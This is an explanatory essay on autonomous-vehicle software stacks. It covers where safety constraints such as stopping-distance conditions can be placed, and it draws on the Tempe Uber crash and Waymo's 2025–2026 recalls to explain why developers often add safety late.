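# Why Safety Constraints in Autonomous Systems Are Often Added Late, and How They Can Be Designed In

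## What is an autonomy stack, and where can a safety constraint sit in it?

An autonomous system is a machine that senses its surroundings, decides what to do and acts without a person steering it. Driverless cars, delivery robots and many drones are examples. The software that does this work is called an autonomy stack, a chain of programs that turns sensor data into decisions, then planned motion, and finally commands to the brakes, steering or motors. Developers often build the parts that drive or fly first and add safety requirements later, as monitors, overrides and patches around software that already does its task. What the programs pass to one another helps explain why this causes trouble.

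### One cycle of the stack

Autoware and Apollo, two open-source platforms for self-driving cars, have much the same layout. *Open-Source Autonomous Driving Software Platforms* (Jung, Paek and Kong, 2025) compares them module by module. In both, localization combines data from satellite positioning, an inertial sensor and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances) into one estimate of where the vehicle is. Perception takes the radar, lidar and camera data and returns a list of objects, each with a position, size and orientation, along with the state of any traffic lights.

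Prediction uses the recent track of each car or pedestrian on that list to estimate where that road user will go. In *Lab2Car* (2024), a paper on a software wrapper for testing experimental planners on real cars, the prediction module from the company Motional forecast eight seconds ahead.

Decision making then chooses the next type of manoeuvre, such as keeping the lane, changing lanes, waiting at a junction or parking. Autoware computes its lane-driving and parking scenarios in parallel and activates one based on the distance to the destination, whereas Apollo, as Jung and colleagues describe it, selects a scenario first and computes a trajectory only for that one.

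The trajectory planner turns the chosen manoeuvre into a path with timing or speeds attached. Ishii (2026), in *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, describes Autoware's version as a sequence of waypoints, each with a position, a heading and a speed. The feedback controller picks a target waypoint and computes a steering angle and an acceleration (negative for braking), by default every 0.03 seconds. The vehicle's measured motion goes back to the controller, which corrects the next command, and to perception, where the cycle starts again.

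Lower layers generally run faster. Matni, Ames and Doyle (2024), in *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture*, describe the usual arrangement as slow and flexible at the top and fast and simple at the bottom, where motor controllers can update at more than 1,000 Hz (times per second). The middle of the stack is much slower. In Motional's road tests, perception ran at 20 Hz, and prediction and planning at 10 Hz. An Autoware-derived application in *Enabling Level-4 Autonomous Driving on a Single $1k Off-the-Shelf Card* (2021) also plans at 10 Hz, but the vehicle executes commands at 100 Hz. Off-road vehicles vary more. The robot in *An Open-Source LiDAR and Monocular Off-Road Autonomous Navigation Stack* (2026) perceives at 20 Hz with lidar and plans its path at 12 Hz. *AlphaTruck* (2026) reports planning and control together at 30 to 50 Hz, but the lidar refreshes the terrain map at only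 10 Hz, so the vehicle plans several times on the same map.

So the fast layers regularly work with old information. At 10 m/s, a car covers a metre between two updates of a 10 Hz planner, and if perception misses its deadline, the controller must still issue a command. How much this hurts driving depends on what the controller does between updates. In closed-loop driving tests, *Beyond Planning* (2026) slowed perception to 5 Hz and held each command constant until the next update, and driving performance collapsed. The same network did well at that rate when a fast controller kept correcting the command between updates.

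Some stacks use an end-to-end model instead of separate layers. This is a single trained network that maps sensor data to a trajectory or to commands, so it may have no boundary between prediction and planning where anything can be checked. Some vehicles carry both designs. *An Exposure-Time-Aligned Primary-Path Architecture for Autonomous-Driving ECUs* (2026) describes a production driving computer that runs a modular planner and an end-to-end model side by side. In one frame from a real drive, the modular trajectory continues straight while the end-to-end trajectory slows and turns right.

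### Safe states and recoverable states

A safety constraint is a condition that the system must never violate. Suppose a vehicle is moving at speed *v* toward an obstacle at distance *d* and can brake at a constant rate *a*. The simplest constraint is that the vehicle must not hit the obstacle, so *d* must never fall below zero. The safe set is the set of all combinations of distance and speed that meet this condition.

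Being in the safe set is not enough. Under full braking the vehicle needs *v*/*a* seconds to stop, and its average speed on the way is *v*/2, so it can stop in time only if

*d* ≥ *v*²/(2*a*).

At 10 m/s, a vehicle whose brakes deliver 5 m/s² needs two seconds and 10 m to stop. If it is *d* = 8 m from an obstacle, a check on distance alone finds no problem because it hasn't hit anything. Yet even with full braking, it will reach the obstacle at √(*v*² − 2*ad*), or about 4.5 m/s. The combinations of speed and distance that satisfy the inequality make up the recoverable set, which is the part of the safe set from which some available action keeps the system safe from then on. At 8 m, the highest recoverable speed is about 8.9 m/s, so slowing slightly before that point would have prevented the collision.

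Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, works through the same case with a robot and a wall. What roboticists call inevitable collision states are those from which the robot can no longer avoid a collision. In practice, the recoverable set has a more complicated shape, because a vehicle can steer as well as brake and a moving obstacle can make a collision unavoidable while it is still far away. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis computes the set by checking, for every state, whether any possible manoeuvre avoids collision. One solution can take seconds to minutes even for a robot with few state variables, which is far too slow to repeat for each new scene. This partly explains why, as Derajić observes, robot navigation most commonly treats safety as a geometric requirement that the robot and the obstacle not overlap.

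The terms for these sets are easy to confuse. Derajić uses "constraint set" for the larger set and "maximal safe set" for the recoverable one, while *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) uses "viability kernel" for the largest set that a controller can keep the system inside. A claim that a vehicle "stays in the safe set" can therefore mean either that it has not hit anything yet or that it can always avoid doing so. Engineers can remove the ambiguity by using the stopping condition as the constraint, so that the vehicle must always be able to stop before the obstacle.

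### Where the constraint can sit

A team that wants its vehicle to respect that stopping condition can add it to the planner's objective as a penalty, impose it on every plan as a hard constraint, train a network to respect it, give it to a separate monitor that can override, or leave it to a human supervisor.

A penalty is the easiest option to add. Many planners compare candidate trajectories by a cost that grows with lost time, harsh braking and distance from the route, and the team adds another term for trajectories that leave too little room to stop. But the planner weighs this term against the others. If a 2 m shortfall in stopping room adds less to the total cost than the delay from slowing down, the planner is working correctly when it returns the trajectory with the shortfall. Derajić makes the same point about a cost on the last state of a plan, which can discourage a bad state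 but cannot exclude it.

A hard constraint rules out any trajectory that violates it. *Perspectives on the System-level Design of a Safe Autonomous Driving Stack* (Hawasly, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2022) describes a planner with such constraints at the British company Five AI. The planner's hard constraints cover the vehicle's physical limits and collision avoidance, while progress and comfort are soft constraints that it can trade off against each other.

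Safety depends on which condition the team makes hard. A planner that only rules out contact over the next half second will accept a plan from the 8 m state, since even without braking the vehicle still has 3 m left when the half second ends. The team can prevent this by requiring the last state of the plan to lie in the recoverable set. In model predictive control, a common method that optimises a short trajectory afresh at every step, Derajić notes that this terminal condition is the only constraint that can enforce anything beyond the end of the plan. A solver given hard conditions may still fail to converge with realistic dynamics, and its success depends on the starting guess, so the vehicle needs a fallback for when no valid plan arrives in time.

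The constraint can also sit in a third place, the training of a neural network. Five's PILOT planner contains a network that learned, in the driving simulator CARLA, to imitate a slower optimiser that plans under hard constraints. At run time, a quick optimisation step corrects the network's output. Hawasly and colleagues report very encouraging results but concede that the combination does not guarantee the specification at all times, because the correction may run out of time. Without the correction, the constraint is only a tendency of the network, and nothing in the software rules out 10 m/s at 8 m.

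A separate safety layer checks or corrects the output of the rest of the stack. One form, the safety filter, forwards commands that meet the safety condition and alters those that do not, whether they come from a planner, a learned policy or a person with a joystick. Runtime assurance is the wider practice of monitoring a running system and bringing in a verified backup when safety is at risk. The mathematics often allows a safety constraint to sit in more than one part of the stack. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) points out that a set in which the system can remain indefinitely can serve as a constraint inside the controller or as the basis of a safety filter.

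A safety layer can also sit far from the brakes. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) says fail-safe supervision is typically at the highest level of the control hierarchy, where it abandons the trip and brings the vehicle to a "minimal risk condition" such as a stop on the shoulder. But a constraint only works if the part of the stack that contains it is running. The drone autopilot PX4 uses nested control loops, and according to PX4's *Controller Diagrams*, some flight modes bypass the outer loop, which controls position. A position limit that existed only in that loop would have no effect in those modes.

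The remaining place for a safety constraint is with the human supervisor. *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) treats the driver interface as a separate layer, through which a person watches the vehicle's status and steps in when the system fails or meets an unusual case. If the person needs one second to react to a warning, the vehicle covers 10 m before braking starts and another 10 m before it stops, so the warning has to come 20 m before the point where the vehicle must stop.

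### Added on or designed in

To judge whether a safety constraint was designed in or added on, it is useful to ask whether the developers derived it from a hazard (a way the system could cause harm), whether the other layers take it into account, and whether each interface's specification includes what the interface must preserve. Location alone is a less useful guide, because a penalty deep inside the planner may be a patch from the week after a crash, and a monitor on its own computer may have been part of the original design.

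The hazard comes first because a constraint can be perfectly reliable and still be the wrong one. Hawasly and colleagues cite the safety researcher Nancy Leveson's point that reliability does not guarantee safety. In the braking example, if the specification covers only contact, every component can meet it while the vehicle rolls into the 8 m state.

Where a safety constraint sits affects what the planner does before the monitor has to act. If an emergency-braking monitor enforces the stopping distance but the planner doesn't account for it, the planner will keep proposing 10 m/s as the gap closes, and the monitor will keep intervening at the last moment. A planner that includes the constraint slows down earlier, so the monitor rarely has to intervene. Hawasly and colleagues similarly argue that it is better to put safety specifications into the planner at design time than to validate a planner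 that was designed without them.

A good constraint can be lost at an interface. In Ishii's description of Autoware, a waypoint holds a position, a heading and a speed. It has no field to record that a plan is recoverable only if the brakes deliver 5 m/s². If they deliver only 4 m/s², the stopping distance grows from 10 m to 12.5 m, but the waypoints do not change. An interface that passes the test would carry the braking assumption along with the plan. In a related idea from layered control theory, the planner tightens its own constraints by the controller's expected error.

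A physically separate layer can pass this test. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) puts a verified safety layer beside a car's machine-learning software. The layer addresses a specific hazard, an obstacle that the learned perception misses. When the machine-learning software proposes an action that violates the safety layer's constraints, the layer first sends back the violated constraints in a form the software can use and requests a new proposal. It takes over only if that proposal also fails.

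The design's safety guarantee holds only under stated conditions. Its lidar-based detector is guaranteed to find an obstacle only if the obstacle is tall enough for its distance, so the guarantee applies only up to a maximum speed. The proof also assumes that the car starts in the recoverable set, the states from which the safety layer can always find a safe action. An earlier version, Perception Simplex, also had a verified detector, but information flowed only one way and the only override was a full stop. Bansal and colleagues present their design as an addition to a working stack, so its effect on the driving depends on how well the existing planner can use the constraints it receives.

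A separate monitor is still useful when the planner already respects the stopping distance. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), named after the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, argues that a planner's own rewards, costs and constraints are not independent evidence that the vehicle behaves predictably or that its fallback works. A monitor that does not share the planner's objective has to measure what the vehicle actually did. The safety case, the structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for its use, should report those measurements separately.

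## What do crashes and recalls show about safety added late?

Accident investigators can sometimes see where a safety constraint sat in a stack and what happened to it. They documented this in unusual detail for a test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The recalls that the robotaxi company Waymo filed in 2025 and 2026 contain less engineering detail, but they cover several rounds of failure and repair in one fleet.

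### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 was driving itself at about 45 mph (20 m/s) on test software from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, with an operator in the driver's seat to supervise. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The *Vehicle Automation Report* from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, describes what the car recorded in the last seconds before the crash.

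| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Static, partly in the car's lane |
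| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors tracked her for 5.6 seconds, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software ignored her earlier positions when predicting her path, so it could not work out which way she was moving. It predicted either that she would stay put or that she would move as objects of that class usually do, such as a bicycle riding along a traffic lane. An object classed as "other" had no expected behaviour, and the planner disregarded it unless it was directly in the car's way. Uber's design also did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

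Uber capped automatic braking at 7 m/s² and capped the rate at which braking could build up, known as jerk, at 5 m/s³. Within those limits a car at 45 mph needs about 42 m to stop, so this car could have stopped short of the woman if it had started braking a little over two seconds before impact. At that point the software predicted that she would travel along the next lane. The stopping condition from the braking example would therefore have been met, because her predicted path did not put her in front of the car.

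At 1.5 seconds the planner found a way around her to the right. By 1.2 seconds that path no longer worked, and the software registered an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation that needs more braking or jerk than the caps allow. This triggered what Uber called action suppression, in which the software held back its planned braking for one second while it verified the hazard and calculated another path, or until the operator took over. Uber told investigators that it added the delay because it worried that the unfinished software would detect hazards that weren't there and brake violently.

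After the one-second delay, the software would brake as hard as the caps allowed if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alarm and begin to slow gradually. It would not brake at full strength just to soften the impact. An emergency was defined as a situation in which braking within the caps could not prevent a collision, so waiting could help only if the pedestrian moved clear, the prediction proved wrong or the operator stepped in. In Tempe, none of these happened in time. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, the operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph, killing her.

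Braking 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was roughly 22 m away, would have been too late to prevent the collision but could have reduced the car's speed. A rough calculation from the logged speeds suggests that immediate braking under Uber's caps would have cut the impact speed to between 30 and 35 mph. With the jerk cap at 20 m/s³, the value Uber adopted after the crash, it would have been a little over 20 mph. The cap on how quickly braking could build up therefore mattered about as much as the delay. The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), found that ruling out emergency braking when a crash had become unavoidable increased the risk of testing on public roads.

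The car had left the factory with Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which worked whenever a person drove but switched off as soon as Uber's software took control. Uber and Volvo gave two reasons for this. Uber's radars used the same frequencies as Volvo's, so each system was likely to misread the other's signals. Volvo also had not designed the brake module to choose between the two systems if both sent braking commands at once. The Board found that Uber had removed a layer of redundancy without fully replacing it.

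That left the operator to prevent the crash, and she was looking at her phone. The Board named her distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators as contributing factors, and attributed both to the company's safety culture. It also found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But Uber's system relied most on the operator's attention in emergencies where the software would not brake hard.

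Uber took its test cars off public roads the next day. When it resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 25 mph, it had dropped action suppression and allowed emergency braking even when braking could only reduce the force of a crash. The prediction software now kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed. Volvo's emergency braking stayed on, which required new frequencies for Uber's radars and an agreed order of priority for braking commands. Only restoring Volvo's system added a separate safety layer, while the other changes corrected the software that drove the car. Uber had planned some of its changes before the crash.

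The evidence that the changes worked is limited. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but only at speeds of up to 25 mph, where there is less need to brake early. It also ran the sensor data from Tempe through a later version of the software and reported that the car would have begun braking more than four seconds before impact. The developers already knew what had gone wrong in that scene, so the replay is a weak test of how the software would handle other scenes.

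### Waymo and the school buses

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. It then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side, close to students who were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025).

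By late November the Austin school district had documented 19 violations and asked Waymo to stop operating when students were travelling to and from school. The head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it would comply and whether it had a fix (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). A district spokesperson told CBS News that Waymo had refused to suspend service during those hours (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*).

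According to Waymo's explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its software had for some time included a feature meant to keep its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, Waymo released a version with a new method for predicting other road users' intentions, and the cars began to misjudge their encounters with school buses. A car correctly waiting for a bus would compute that it was in the bus's way and drive off to clear the road.

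So the software already required the cars to stop, and the cars involved were stopping or had stopped. It lacked a reliable rule that staying stopped for a school bus takes priority over getting out of a bus's way, and a change to the prediction module exposed this gap. The cars behaved as if their planner weighed a safety penalty against other penalties, although Waymo did not state in its filing whether the software used penalties, fixed rules or a learned model to settle the conflict.

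Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October and installed a fix across the whole fleet between 5 and 17 November, outside the normal release schedule. The company decided on 2 December to recall 3,067 vehicles and filed the recall on 10 December. It knew of 12 citations linked to the defect and no collisions. Because Waymo owns its cars and updates them itself, the recall was a formal report on software it had already replaced.

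CBS News reported that Waymo had at least two dozen violations in Austin by late January 2026, at least four of them after the update. The Atlanta schools had recorded nine since May 2025 (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*).

The NTSB opened its own investigation that month. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), its preliminary account of one incident, describes a different failure. On 12 January an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was loading students. It then sent Waymo's remote assistance staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles, all driven by people, also passed the bus during that stop.

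Until the reply arrived, the software did what the November remedy was supposed to make it do. The person there to help with uncertain cases then gave a wrong answer, and the car moved on that answer alone. A different design could have required a second check before a remote answer released a car from a stop in front of children. In its preliminary account, the Board does not determine a probable cause or say how many of the other violations involved remote staff. It later added a violation of 25 March to the investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*.

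In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to review whether a recall's fix was adequate. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo reported the fix complete, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

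The regulator's count and Waymo's reply are compatible, because the weekly rate of incidents could have fallen even if most of them came after the remedy. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the remedy reached every car, and almost a year had passed since then when NHTSA opened the query. Even if all the later incidents fell between November and March, that period is about twice as long as the earlier one. Still, incidents continued after the remedy, so it did not fully fix the defect. Citations are also a narrower measure than incidents. Waymo found the first event it traced to the defect, on 22 September 2025, through its own monitoring, and that event led to no citation.

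### Floods and closed lanes

Waymo decided on two more recalls in the first half of 2026, both because its cars did not respond cautiously enough to a hazard. On 20 April an empty car on a 40 mph road detected flood water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. The recall followed on 6 May and covered 3,791 vehicles (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). As an interim remedy, Waymo used map changes and weather controls to keep the cars off faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. This restricted where the cars could drive but did not change how they responded to water, and Waymo was still developing a final remedy when it filed the report.

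The other recall concerned freeway construction. Six times in Phoenix in April, Waymo's cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 vehicles. In it, Waymo said the software had wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The remedy, which reached every driverless car by 29 June, improved recognition of construction zones, changed the software's priorities and made a car slow down when it might be in a construction zone.

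In November, three Waymos entered a construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, and another tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from the state's freeways, noting that the new incidents came after corrective actions for the May incidents (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Waymo stopped driving on freeways nationwide.

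On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The first, for closed freeway lanes, had no remedy yet. The second, for intersections where police direct traffic by hand, followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's signal and something then briefly hid the officer from view. Waymo had completed the update for the second recall on 6 November. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, put the number of vehicles at 4,488.

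In both the flood incident and the school-bus behaviour in the December recall, the software detected what it needed to but chose the wrong response, so better sensors alone would not have prevented either. Both were failures in how the software ranks one requirement against another. The filing on construction zones is consistent with either the same kind of failure or a failure of recognition. The repeat incidents on freeways suggest that correcting the known cases may not prevent the next one.

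### From a patch back to the design

A late patch shows that developers missed a requirement or implemented it badly, but it doesn't show how they designed the architecture. A team that derived every safety constraint from a hazard before writing any code would still issue patches, because it would make mistakes and its cars would meet situations that nobody had listed. Waymo may well have designed in both the rule to stop for school buses and the rule to let buses through. If so, the defect came from a conflict between those rules after an update.

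The Tempe investigation supports stronger conclusions about design than Waymo's recall filings do, because the NTSB had the car's data, the limits on its braking, and the reasons Uber and Volvo gave for switching off Volvo's automatic braking. Those records show particular design choices that made the crash worse, but they concern one crash of a prototype in 2018. Waymo's filings are more recent and cover a commercial fleet, but each explains the defect in only a few sentences. Waymo also left the standard form's field for the cause blank in its December 2025 filing on school buses and in its 2026 filings on flooded roads and construction zones.

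The sample is also skewed. Austin's school buses carry cameras that record the vehicles passing them, so a violation there is more likely to be discovered than one in a district without cameras. NHTSA considered it highly likely that similar incidents had occurred before the one in Atlanta. Filing dates can be misleading too. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) records that Waymo recalled 1,212 vehicles in May 2025 over software that predated a November 2024 release. A constraint that works as designed produces no recall, so a list of recalls cannot show whether designed-in constraints fail less often than added ones.

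### Waymo's crash rate

Waymo's crash record looks much better than its recall record. In the cities where it operates, the company claims 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes with injured pedestrians than human drivers have. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) notes that independent analyses by the technology site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that the cars are safer, although the percentages are Waymo's own. The number of crashes involving Waymos in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew, but the rate per million miles was falling, according to an analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

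A crash can be evidence that a constraint partly worked. In January 2026, a Waymo in Santa Monica hit a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked vehicle. Waymo says the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and the company's peer-reviewed model predicts that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. Blad reports that the child had minor injuries. Uber's design ruled out this kind of braking, which makes a collision less severe when the car can no longer avoid it. NHTSA is investigating whether the Waymo should have been driving more cautiously near a school.

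Crash rates leave out most of the failures described above. The school-bus violations that Waymo reported in its December recall involved no collisions, so crash comparisons omit them. The 12 citations in that filing amount to about one per 1.2 million miles, assuming the fleet drove the roughly two million miles a week that NHTSA attributed to it in October 2025. Even that rate is a poor measure of how well the cars handle school buses, because most of those miles involved no stopped bus. Waymo says its cars encounter school buses "thousands" of times a week, which is too vague to calculate a failure rate.

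Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, was confident that its cars handle school buses better than people do, and mentioned that human drivers in Austin had committed more than 10,000 violations a year. But Austin has far more human drivers than Waymos, so a fair comparison would need the number of stopped buses each group encountered.

A software fault can also affect every car in a fleet, whereas one driver may misread a line of cones that the next driver reads correctly. Waymo estimated that all 3,871 cars in the construction recall had the defect, and seven of them made the error on the same day. A successful repair also reaches every car, and the school-bus update took less than two weeks to install. Until a fault is repaired, a fleet can have an excellent average safety record over millions of miles even though every car is liable to fail in the same rare situation.

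## Why do developers leave safety until late?

Some safety work comes late because some hazards are harder to foresee than others. The conflict between Waymo's responses to school buses, for example, surfaced only after an update. But a team could list other hazards before writing any software, such as a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk, as in Tempe. Safety work also comes late because developers tend to get the system to do its task first, start from parts made for other purposes, split the work among specialists and face pressure to get a product to market.

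The evidence for these causes is uneven, partly because companies keep their development methods to themselves. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, 2025) found only a few earlier studies based on practitioners' own experience. Its 2019 survey drew 129 responses on how teams specified, certified and verified their systems, but its research questions did not include when safety work began. Most claims about timing rest on the judgement of experienced engineers, with few records of what teams did and when.

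### Hazards that nobody can list in advance

*Trustworthy Autonomous System Development* (Sifakis and Harel, 2023) states that engineers of autonomous vehicles, unlike those of aircraft and trains, have not followed a "safety by design" concept. Sifakis and Harel argue that traditional methods do not suit autonomous vehicles. Those methods follow the V-model, in which engineers write requirements for the whole system, break them down into requirements for each component, and then test from the components up to the finished vehicle. This works only if the engineers know the requirements at the start.

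The traditional way to handle risk is to list the hazards and design a way to detect, contain and recover from each one. Engineers have done this successfully for automated systems in aircraft and factories, but Sifakis and Harel say that it doesn't work well in complex and unpredictable surroundings. They cite a study that identified 176 types of hazard for autonomous vehicles. A team could perhaps design a response to each, but hazards also occur together, and 176 types make 15,400 possible pairs and almost 900,000 groups of three. Other hazards come from the way vehicles interact. If four cars reach a four-way stop together and each strictly follows the right-of-way rule, they can all be left waiting for one another, even though each car is safe on its own.

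Learned components make the problem worse because they have no specification to check against. An engineer can write down what a brake controller must do, but nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of camera pixels, so the network learns from labelled examples instead. Sifakis and Harel suggest verifying the rest of the stack on the assumption that the learned parts are correct. In the braking example, an engineer could prove that a car at 10 m/s stops in time if perception reports the obstacle at least 10 m ahead and the brakes respond at once with 5 m/s². The proof would not cover an obstacle first reported at 8 m. To state the assumption, the team must define correct perception, presumably as a probability, and a realistic figure is hard to choose before anyone has trained and tested the network.

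Sifakis and Harel explain persuasively why teams miss rare hazards, but their claim about the industry is a judgement that they do not support with a count of companies or projects. They also describe Waymo's technology as end-to-end machine learning alone, which fits poorly with Waymo's description of a separate method for predicting what other road users intend. The contrast with aerospace has some support from practitioners. In interviews before their survey of the safety profession, *Safety Practice and its Practitioners* (2018), Gleirscher and Nyokabi heard several times that safety practice was less developed in the car industry than in fields such as aerospace.

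The explanation also doesn't account for hazards that everyone knows about. Sifakis and Harel themselves say that engineers can usually formalise short-term goals, such as keeping a distance from obstacles, and meet them with established control theory. A team can therefore write down the stopping condition on the first day of a project, and the complexity of the road doesn't explain a failure to do so.

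### The task comes first

A demonstration shows whether a robot can do its job, but rarely how it copes with unusual situations. If a hazard occurs once in 10,000 miles, a ten-mile demonstration has about a one in 1,000 chance of including it. Without the hazard, software that handles it looks no better than software that ignores it, and may look worse if the safety constraint makes the vehicle drive more slowly. A team that has to show progress to a customer or funder therefore has good reason to spend its first months on the nominal controller, the part of the software that performs the task.

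Normal operation is also easier to test than abnormal behaviour. Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues cite earlier work on autonomous components, which found that test procedures and expected results were easier to obtain for normal functions. A delivery robot on a normal run should deliver the parcel. To test what happens when a wheel slips on a ramp as a child runs past, someone must first decide what the robot should do.

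Once the nominal controller works, other programs come to depend on the data it sends and receives. Autoware's waypoints, for instance, don't include a braking rate. Suppose a team using a similar format learns from road tests that its vehicle brakes at only 4 m/s² on wet roads, so the planner and controller should both allow 12.5 m to stop from 10 m/s. To add a braking rate to the waypoints, the team has to change both programs, and probably the simulator and the recorded test data as well. A monitor that brakes 12.5 m from an obstacle requires none of these changes, so a team close to a deadline will probably add the monitor instead.

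Published research seems to favour task performance over safety. *Human-Robot Red Teaming for Safety-Aware Reasoning* (2025) states that robotics research has greatly improved what robots can do, but that researchers often do not consider whether the robots do it safely. This is a brief remark supported by a single reference. *Is the Rush to Machine Learning Jeopardizing Safety?* (2021) surveyed the literature and found that almost all the effort in the car industry went into using machine learning to design safety-critical systems or to evaluate safety, which would leave little for the safety of the learned components themselves. The paper describes this as disconcerting but cautions that its selection of journals and conferences might not be representative, and the field has changed a great deal since 2021.

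Neither source tests whether teams start safety work earlier when a benchmark or a funder rewards it. Incentives could plausibly cause the delay, but there is little direct evidence that they do.

### Parts made for other purposes

Few teams build a whole software stack from scratch. Sifakis and Harel observe that developers often create complex systems by modifying existing ones and reusing many of their components, so many design decisions predate the new system's requirements. Robotics relies heavily on middleware, shared software that a robot's programs use to exchange messages. *Software Engineering for Robotics* (Le Goues, Elbaum and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a research group that develops a new perception system for a mobile robot while keeping existing navigation software.

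The group also inherits the assumptions about inputs built into the navigation software. Le Goues and colleagues describe the layers of a robot as "leaky", meaning that a component's behaviour can change in ways its documentation and specification do not capture, and they add that developers struggle to maintain the contracts between layers when assembling a system. A pretrained network brings further assumptions because someone else chose the training data. The team using it may have to find the gaps by testing, whereas it could have collected examples of the hazards it had identified if it had trained its own model.

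Developers sometimes use robots for tasks beyond their original safety limits, which *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (2025) lists among the key challenges for assurance. Uber's test car had a similar problem. Uber could start testing sooner by switching off Volvo's emergency braking than by first resolving its conflicts with Uber's self-driving system.

Reuse also makes later changes harder to judge. Before engineers alter a safety-critical system, they are supposed to work out what else the change will affect. Gleirscher and Nyokabi describe a study in which Borg and colleagues interviewed 14 safety practitioners about this analysis. The practitioners had trouble understanding its purpose, had more information than they could process, and struggled to trust and update earlier analyses. When a team can't tell what a change to the planner will break, adding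 a separate layer instead looks attractive.

Reuse can also help safety if a component comes with good evidence and the new system stays within the component's documented limits. The Tempe investigation shows a reused vehicle losing a safety feature, but one case can't show how common such losses are.

### Specialists and the gaps between them

The stopping condition depends on work by several kinds of engineer. Suppose a machine-learning engineer reports that a detector finds 98% of the pedestrians in a test set. The control engineer needs to know how far away a pedestrian will be when the detector first finds them. The safety engineer needs to know how often, per hour of driving, the car will fail to see someone in time. Neither can work this out from the 98% figure, because the missed pedestrians may have been near or far, and the detector may miss the same person in many frames in a row.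 If nobody is responsible for converting one figure into another, the team may not notice the problem until it puts the parts together.

Several interview studies have looked at this division of labour. *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023) draws on interviews with ten people, including a functional safety manager for sensor systems and a developer who also tested automatic driving functions. The researchers were interested in roles ranging from requirements engineers and product owners to model developers and data engineers, which suggests how many people can influence what a network learns or what a monitor checks. *Automotive Perception Software Development* (2023) draws on group interviews and a workshop in the Swedish car industry. Its interviewers asked, among other things, how machine-learning models can become part of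 a safety case.

In seven interviews summarised by Gleirscher and Nyokabi, safety practitioners from aviation, the car industry and rail reported an unclear separation between work on the system and work on its software. *An explorative study on how human-robot interaction is taken into account* (2021) points to a gap between robotics engineers and specialists in human factors, who study how people use machines. Le Goues and colleagues' report, based on a workshop with 53 attendees (72% academic researchers and 23% from industry), describes gaps between areas of expertise within development teams, as well as knowledge scattered across organisations whose incentives often conflict.

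Gleirscher and Nyokabi also cite Conway's law, which says that a system's structure tends to resemble the communication structure of the organisation that builds it. By that logic, a company whose safety engineers work apart from its planning engineers tends to produce a planner designed without regard to the safety layer. Some separation is deliberate, because a small independent layer is easier to verify.

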